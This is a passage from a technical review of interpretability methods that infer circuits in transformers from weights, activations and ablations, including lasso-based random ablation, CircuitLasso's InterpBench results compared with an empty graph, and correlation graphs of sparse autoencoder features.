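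This result assumes faithfulness and no unmeasured causes. Without those assumptions, the numbers are much larger:

- *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) proves that a researcher who can't rule out unmeasured causes needs on the order of N interventions, even if there are no such causes.
- *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that interventions on every variable, one at a time, are sufficient when there are unmeasured causes and selection effects. In the worst case, all N are necessary.
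- *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) uses a weaker form of faithfulness and limits how many variables the researcher can set at once. Its method takes on the order of N² interventions, or about 256 million for 16,000 units. The limit must also be high enough to block every indirect path between two unconnected units.

### What the weights settle

These counts matter less for a transformer, because its architecture already gives the direction of every connection. The weights also give the strength of each direct path. If one neuron writes to the residual stream along a vector w_out and a later neuron reads along w_in, the direct weight between them is w_in · w_out, apart from normalisation.

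Knowing which connections exist does little to narrow down the circuit because, as Hanna and colleagues note, the residual stream connects every head or MLP layer to all later ones. Which of these connections matter depends on the inputs. In the tiny model of Turner and colleagues, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was large but contributed nothing useful to the model's predictions.

The weights can still help predict how a network responds to an intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions responded. The overlap between the neurons' write vectors and the directions' read vectors, computed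 from the weights alone, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the strength of the response. However, the overlap did not predict whether a direction would reinforce or oppose the signal.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs use both the weights and the activations. Ameisen and colleagues build one for a single prompt from the features that are active on it. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took on that prompt, which makes the effect of one feature on the input of another linear. Each edge is then the earlier feature's activation times the direct weight. For example, three earlier features might contribute to a later one as follows:

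| Earlier feature | Activation | Direct weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ranking the features by weight alone would put C first, although C has no effect on this prompt, and ranking them by activation alone would ignore the weight connecting each one to the later feature.

The basic graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information the heads move but not why they attend where they do. Kamath and colleagues extended the method to cover why heads attend where they do. The graph also describes learned features that only approximate the model's own calculation, so researchers check its main paths by intervening. Yin and colleagues describe their regression as complementary because it gives one circuit for a whole task rather than one per prompt.

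### Random ablations and sparse regression

Compressed sensing applies most directly when the researcher chooses the measurements, and interventions make this possible. Ablating a component means overriding its output, often by setting it to zero. A researcher can ablate many random sets of components and use regression to estimate how much each component matters.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used ordinary linear regression to estimate how each component of a model affects its predictions. For an image classifier with 22,720 components, they ran 100,000 random ablations, each switching off 5% of the components. The fitted scores predicted the results of new ablations with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from ablating components one at a time. Because they did not assume sparsity, they needed more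 runs than components.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, replaced this regression with the lasso. Their equation is

y = Φx + noise.

Here Φ_ij is 1 if run i ablates head j and 0 otherwise, y lists the model's accuracy in each run, and x lists each head's effect. Random ablation makes the columns of Φ nearly uncorrelated, even for heads that behave almost identically on ordinary text, so the irrepresentability condition is much easier to meet than with recorded activations. For 5 important heads among 1,024, Wainwright's formula gives about 75 as the number of runs needed, although it assumes Gaussian measurements and additive effects.

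They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, using 100 maths questions per run. They then ablated the top five heads from each method:

| Method | Runs | Fall in maths accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search, one head at a time | 5,120 | 55.4 |
| Single pass, one head at a time | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Random ablations and lasso | 100 | 48.4 |

The method found heads that matter, but the list of them was not stable. When the single-pass ranking is treated as the truth, 100 runs recovered only a third of the top five heads on average, and 300 runs recovered about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the effect, so the order of the rest is uncertain. The five heads are also not a complete circuit, since the model performed poorly when the researchers kept only the task-specific heads.

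The result also gives each head's effect on accuracy, not the connections between heads. In principle, a researcher could find one unit's inputs by recording that unit's activation instead of accuracy. The coefficients would include indirect effects unless the researcher held the intermediate units fixed.

The linear model treats interactions between components as noise. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) look for interactions directly, but between input words rather than parts of a model. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are positive only in combination. The researchers assume that only a few combinations matter, and use an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide in each run. A decoding algorithm can then recover each important combination despite noise. The method works on inputs of about 1,000 words but takes tens of thousands of runs.

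In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They noticed that important combinations usually contain smaller combinations that also matter, a pattern that decision trees learn easily. They applied the method to groups of 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model kept more of its accuracy when they used ProxySPEX rather than the lasso to choose which heads to remove.

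Bair and colleagues found that their own method, with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, reduced maths accuracy about as much as ProxySPEX did with 500 runs over 96 heads. But they gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of its original number of runs. Interactions probably also matter more for removing many heads at once than for finding the five most important.

Developers can also make the model sparser. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), 9 heads were enough to account for a behaviour in a model with extra training for sparse attention, compared with 61 in the original.

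### Costs and unnatural states

All of this takes much less compute for attention heads than for features, which can have hundreds of millions of candidate connections between two layers. A researcher studying a single prompt can skip the features that are inactive on it, because setting them to zero changes nothing, but the result then holds only for that prompt.

Ablation can also put a model into a state it never reaches in normal use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that setting an output to zero can cause effects unrelated to the component's actual role. Ahmad and colleagues measure this by placing every ablation on a scale where 1 is the unit's normal value on a prompt, −1 is its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint, where the unit carries no information about the answer.

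Suppose a unit's activation is 11 on true statements and 9 on false ones, with a mean of 10. The signal is the deviation from that mean, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Setting the unit to zero makes the deviation −10 in both cases. On a true statement, this reverses the signal and pushes it far beyond the normal value for a false one. On a false statement, it strengthens the signal tenfold. Setting the unit to its mean would remove the signal in both cases.

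The choice of ablation therefore affects the conclusion. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that it can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Patching in a value from another prompt is usually safer, but *Certified Interventional Fidelity* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching some directions in activation space produced an effect through normally dormant pathways.

### Backup components

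An ablation can also have almost no effect because other components compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name into a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model's preference for the correct name was originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated.

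A completely dormant backup can be provably impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant unit using each unit's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. One solution is to ablate the main heads first and then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model, but it requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

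Random ablations can find backups without this knowledge. Suppose a model answers correctly unless two particular heads are both ablated, so ablating either one alone has no effect. If each run ablates every head with probability p, ablating one of the two changes the answer only when the other is also ablated, which happens with probability p. A linear regression therefore gives each a coefficient of −p. This signal is weak at an ablation rate of 5% and strong at 50%, but a model with half its heads ablated is far from its normal state.

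Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components don't switch on. A later component contributes a + gλ to the answer, where λ is the strength of the earlier signal. If g is negative, the component always works against the signal, so removing the signal increases its contribution. With a = 0.5 and g = −0.5, its contribution is zero in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0.5 once the signal is removed (λ = 0), so it looks like a dormant backup. Changing the signal in several steps can distinguish the two explanations, because a backup that switches on would stay at zero until the signal fell below some level. In their experiments, 68 of the 81 directions followed the straight line predicted by a + gλ, and 52 of those worked against the signal.

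## What have attempts on language models found?

Few researchers have tried to infer a language model's internal connections from its activations alone, and most of those who did had no known circuit to check their results against. Yin and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a regression method they call CircuitLasso. On small models with known circuits, it made about as many errors as the best intervention-based method in the comparison and took a third of the time. But these circuits have so few edges that a graph with no edges would also make few errors.

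### How CircuitLasso works

CircuitLasso records activations at chosen locations in a model, such as the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, and puts them in the order the model computes them. It then uses lasso to regress each activation on all the earlier ones. Because the order comes from the architecture, the method can't benefit from sorting variables by variance, which Reisach and colleagues found explained some good results on simulated data.

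Yin and colleagues treat the part of an activation that the regression fails to predict as the error from approximating a nonlinear calculation with a linear one. This error can depend on the inputs, which most identifiability theorems rule out, but Yin and colleagues do not rely on those theorems. They argue that a real connection will still usually have a non-zero coefficient and that the penalty filters out weak dependencies.

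Inferring connections from correlations can fail, as two earlier examples show. In the product of two independent inputs, both real connections have coefficients of zero, and in the detector of French legal text, a false connection is as strong as the real ones. Only experiments can show how common such cases are in real models.

### The test on known circuits

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most of the circuits come from short programs that the tool Tracr can compile into transformers. Compiled models look unnatural because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained new transformers to carry out the same steps. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value on another input, made the matching replacement in the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They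 also replaced activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. The 16 main models pass both checks on all the validation data.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on these 16 models and on a seventeenth that completes sentences with the right name. They compared it with EAP and EAP-IG, the gradient-based approximations to activation patching. They scored each method by structural Hamming distance, which is the number of false edges plus the number of missing ones:

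| Method | Average errors per task | Average seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | About 60 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |

CircuitLasso and EAP-IG scored the same on 11 of the 16 main models and differed by at most one error on the other five. Yin and colleagues call the two comparable in accuracy but do not claim that they are statistically equivalent.

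### Comparison with an empty graph

The 16 main circuits have 53 true edges in total, or about 3.3 each. A method that always returned an empty graph would therefore make 3.3 errors per circuit. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but the totals follow from its results for each circuit:

| Method | True edges found, out of 53 | False edges | Errors per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 0 | 0 | 3.31 |
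| EAP | 17 | 14 | 3.08 |
| CircuitLasso | 23 | 7 | 2.35 |
| EAP-IG | 27 | 9 | 2.19 |

On average, CircuitLasso made only about one fewer error per circuit than an empty graph, which has no edges. It missed 1.90 edges per circuit, more than half of them, while EAP-IG missed 1.65, almost exactly half. On five of the 16 circuits, CircuitLasso did no better than the empty graph. On two of those it did clearly worse, with 5 errors against the empty graph's 3 and 11 against its 8. All seven of CircuitLasso's false edges came from those two circuits.

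About three quarters of the edges the regression reported were correct, so it did find real structure. The results also support the claim that it performs about as well as EAP-IG. But both methods miss half of the circuit, so "as accurate as the best baseline" is a weaker claim than it seems.

The seventeenth model strongly affects the averages. The difference between the two sets of averages implies that CircuitLasso and EAP-IG each made about 16 errors on it, while plain EAP made about 12. Gupta and colleagues trained the benchmark's version, which has six layers and four heads per layer, to follow a simplified circuit, although Yin and colleagues call this the "real" case.

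The count of true edges also depends on how one draws the graph. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) counts between 72 and 587 edges in each of ten InterpBench circuits, compared with 2 to 8 in the results of Yin and colleagues. An average of three errors would be an excellent result on a circuit with 72 edges. Yin and colleagues' narrower definition may also explain why CircuitLasso, EAP and EAP-IG all failed to find both edges in any of the nine circuits that have only two.

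A better score would measure how well a method ranks true edges above false ones. Gupta and colleagues used AUROC for this in their own tests, and an empty graph has no advantage under that score. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from a slower method that removes edges one at a time. Plain EAP did poorly, and Gupta and colleagues suspect this was because training the models until they were perfect on the task had left them with very small gradients. Beating plain EAP on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that CircuitLasso would beat it on an ordinary model.

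### What made the test easier than a real model

According to Gupta and colleagues, their training makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. If so, there are few irrelevant units that a regression could select by mistake. In the X3 example, the lasso failed because an irrelevant unit varied together with two real inputs, and a unit that never varies can't cause this failure. A language model trained on ordinary text has many units that are active for reasons unrelated to the task. Each InterpBench model also implements only one small algorithm, and Gupta and colleagues warn that results may not transfer to larger models.

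The regression also did not use purely passive observations, because Yin and colleagues pooled the clean prompts with the corrupted ones that EAP needs in order to give each method the same inputs. They never set an activation by hand, but pairing clean and corrupted prompts can make the relevant units vary. For example, if every clean prompt had a plural subject, a unit that detects plurals would have the same value on all of them, and no regression could find its connections. Adding matching prompts with singular subjects would solve this. Choosing such prompts would be harder for a researcher who doesn't yet know what the circuit does.

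Finally, they averaged each activation over all the tokens in a prompt before running the regression. This gives one row of data per prompt, which avoids treating neighbouring tokens as independent samples. But it also discards token order, which may have caused errors when they applied the method to a language model.

### Feature circuits in GPT-2

In their main language-model example, Yin and colleagues used GPT-2 small and 8,551 sentences from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. At each of the 12 layers, an SAE produced 32,768 features. They regressed each layer's features on those of the layer before, which allowed about 1.07 billion possible connections between each pair of adjacent layers. They then traced paths backwards from last-layer features that helped predict whether a sentence was grammatical.

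Many of the paths are easy to interpret. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" has counterparts in every layer from 8 to 12. The layer 11 feature responds only to "himself", while its parent in layer 10 also responds to other "-self" words. However, these SAEs read the residual stream, so a feature in one layer would predict its near-copy in the next even if the layer between them did no relevant computation.

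Yin and colleagues also identified spurious paths. One links a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12, which they suggest is because the two concepts often appear in the same sentence. In one of their examples, "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature is active only on "himself", which comes before "hungry". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hunger feature can't have caused the activation on "himself". Averaging over tokens hides this order, because both features are then active in the same row of data. A regression that kept token positions separate could have ruled out the connection for this sentence.

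They call another path, from eating to hunger, anti-causal because people usually feel hungry before they eat. This is less clearly an error. A model could reasonably infer hunger from words about food, so the direction of a calculation need not match the direction of cause and effect.

The last step of the circuit also explained little. The regression on the final layer's features predicted 72.8% of the labels correctly on new sentences with the best penalty, and 69.1% with a penalty that shrank almost all the coefficients to zero. Yin and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best predictions, although Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that such a penalty can be too small to find the right variables.

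### Tests by ablation and debiasing

Yin and colleagues checked the circuits by ablating features in GPT-2 and measuring how much of its behaviour the circuits accounted for. Their circuits did about as well as those of SHIFT, a method that chooses features by intervention. This is good evidence that the regression selected features that matter, but the ablations didn't test the connections between them.

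They also removed individual edges from the regression by setting their coefficients to zero, and found that a small number of edges accounted for most of the regression's predictions. This experiment didn't change GPT-2, so it can't show that GPT-2 uses the same connections. To test that, a researcher would have to change the earlier feature in GPT-2 and hold the other paths fixed.

In a more practical test, they trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, profession and gender went together, so all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They ranked the SAE features at one layer by their coefficients, looked through the important ones for features related to gender, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on data where gender and profession were independent. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

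| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Sparse probing on the same SAE features | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, with retraining | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.7% | 90.5% |

CircuitLasso took 125 seconds, compared with 1,056 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. This is useful for anyone who wants to remove a bias quickly. But the method used only one layer, so it involved no connections between features, and sparse probing did almost as well. Yin and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness, not a test of circuit discovery.

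### A lasso graph of 131,000 features

CircuitLasso looks for connections between layers. In a preliminary experiment in 2026, a researcher used the lasso to look for a dependence graph within one layer of Gemma 2 27B, using an SAE with about 131,000 features. For each feature, the researcher kept the candidates most strongly correlated with it, then ran a lasso on them. An edge counted only if the regressions for both features selected it, which is the AND rule of neighbourhood selection.

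The researcher repeated this on 30 random samples of text, with 200 activation samples per feature. In each run, a control shuffled every feature's activations separately, which destroys any real relationship between features. Edges that appear as often in the shuffled data as in the real data are probably noise:

| Found in at least | Edges in the real data | Edges expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
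| 1 run | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 runs | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 runs | 31,429 | 110 |
| 10 runs | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 runs | 302 | 0 |

Almost all the edges from a single run could be noise. Keeping only edges that appear in at least two runs reduces the estimated share of noise to about 3.5%, but leaves an average of fewer than one neighbour per feature. The 302 edges that appeared in every run formed some coherent groups, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Many of the smallest groups consisted of near-duplicates of a single feature.

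The researcher lists several limitations. SAE activations are not Gaussian, so the result is not a true precision graph. The edges depend on the initial correlation screening and on several settings that need more testing. Stability across samples of the same dataset doesn't show that the features are faithful to the model.

### Why stable edges can still be wrong

The shuffled control tests whether two features are related at all. It can't distinguish a direct link from a shared cause, because shuffling removes the correlation in either case. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.5 only because both respond to the topic of a document, and no other feature in the dataset represents the topic. With 200 independent samples, this correlation is about seven standard errors from zero. The edge would appear in nearly every run but in no shuffled run, so it would look like one of the most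 reliable edges in the graph.

The same applies to the false connections described earlier, such as the one from X3 and the one between A and C when an SAE learns B only approximately. Resampling protects against having too little data, but it can't reveal a structure that the distribution leaves undetermined, because every sample comes from that same distribution.

Real relationships can also be unstable. If each run has an 80% chance of finding a real edge, the chance that all 30 runs find it is about 0.1%. Near-copies are also unstable, because the lasso may select one in some samples and the other in the rest. The 302 edges are therefore probably a small part of the relationships that a larger sample would find.

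A further control would be to repeat the analysis on an untrained model. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) did this for a graph based on interventions, using tiny networks that sorted points in a plane into four quadrants. Some networks had hand-set weights, and the method recovered the pathways that Bleher had designed into them. Trained networks gave much larger structures than the hand-set ones, but randomly initialised networks gave structures of similar size to the trained ones. For one architecture, five of the 12 structures from random networks were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant. The size of a graph alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the structure in it.

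### Correlations that predict performance

Correlations can contain a lot of information about a model without showing its circuits. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens through a model and computed a matrix of the correlations between every pair of neurons in one layer. They then trained a simple probe to estimate, from this matrix alone, how well the model had predicted the text.

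On three small models, probes on the correlation matrices explained 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity, while probes on the activations explained 39% to 43%. A probe that used only the strongest 1% of the correlations still explained more than 60%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a layer with 768 neurons has 768 activations per token but about 295,000 distinct correlations. The type of text may also explain part of the result, because lists, code and ordinary prose differ in how predictable they are and probably produce different correlations.

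Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the most connected neurons, which they call hubs, matter to the model's performance. Setting the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer to zero reduced accuracy on a broad knowledge test by 45% to 70%, depending on the model. Removing random neurons reduced it by less than 1%. This shows that correlations can help find important neurons, but not that hubs connect directly to the neurons they correlate with.

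Massive activations could explain some of the hubs. In the two models Zheng and colleagues examined, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were the same on every text. Massive activations also occur in the same few coordinates across inputs, and they can create strong correlations between otherwise unrelated coordinates. Massive activations probably don't explain all the hubs, because removing the neurons with the highest activations did less damage than removing the hubs. Zheng and colleagues say they study functional connections rather than the structural ones in the model's architecture.

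### Graphs of related concepts

Other researchers use the coactivation of SAE features to organise large dictionaries. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model and linked features that were active in the same sentences. Features from the same chapter were close together in the graph, and features from the same subchapter formed smaller groups. This may partly be because the researchers favoured features that were concentrated in particular chapters.

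The graph helps show what the model represents, but a graph of which words share a sentence would probably recover some of the same chapters without any model, because the textbook's structure is also visible in its words. Winnicki and colleagues also present a separate graph, which uses a transcoder (a network that learns to reproduce a layer's calculation) to show how features in one layer may affect those in the next.

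Coactivation can also suggest which features are special cases of others. If a feature for tennis is active whenever a feature for tennis rackets is, tennis rackets may be a narrower concept within tennis. The same rule would make skis a special case of snow if skis rarely appeared without it, even though skis are not a kind of snow.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) tested such hierarchies on image data with six SAE designs. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. Some groups were sensible, such as chickens divided into roosters, hens and eggs. Others reflected coincidences, such as a "pool" group that contained both swimming pools and billiard tables because the image model had learned from captions. Feature absorption was a persistent problem, including a milder form in which the general feature stays active but weakens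 as the specific one gets stronger. The graphs' statistics were nevertheless stable across training runs, so here too stability did not mean that the structure was right.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, tested whether such relations can be recovered, using synthetic data in which they were known. The data had 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A feature could be active only when all its parents were. An ordinary SAE learned all 24 features but does not produce a graph. Two methods that allow only one parent per feature correctly identified the full set of parents for 8 and 10 of the features. The team's own method, which compares whole sets of parents and uses the graph to guide the SAE's training, did so for all 24.

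On Gemma 2 2B, the relations from their method passed three checks of prediction, redundancy and meaning 70% of the time, compared with 41% for a graph added to an ordinary SAE after training. They say no reliable ground truth exists for real activations, so these checks measure plausibility, not correctness. In one example, a feature for appellants in lawsuits has three parent features, which respond to appeals, the word "appeal" and the parties to a case. When all three parents were active, the child was active 99% of the time. All four features come from the same layer, so the parents describe the child's meaning and are not its inputs, although the pattern looks like a logical AND.

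### Tests that would be more informative

A stronger test would compare an inferred graph with known connections in a larger model. The transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) would be a natural starting point, because training forces most of their weights to be exactly zero, leaving smaller circuits that are easier to inspect. Nobody appears to have published a test of correlation-based methods on such models.

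*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same approach to train models with about 416 million parameters, in which up to 90% of the weights are zero. If the zeros were spread evenly, an MLP neuron in the sparsest model would have about 205 nonzero input weights out of 2,048. For independent Gaussian inputs with noise, the lasso would need about 3,300 samples to find them, according to Wainwright's formula. But a single neuron's weighted sum has no noise, so ordinary least squares might need only about 2,050 tokens. A harder test would use the neurons' outputs instead of their weighted sums, leave out some units, or look for connections between units several steps apart.

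*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares correlations with interventions in models trained on data from individual cells rather than language. It reports that a graph of coactivation between SAE features converged with a graph from interventions, which also gave the direction, size and sign of each effect. The same comparison on a language model would take relatively little work, since a researcher could take the strongest edges from a correlation graph, intervene on a random sample of them, and report how many have a direct effect.
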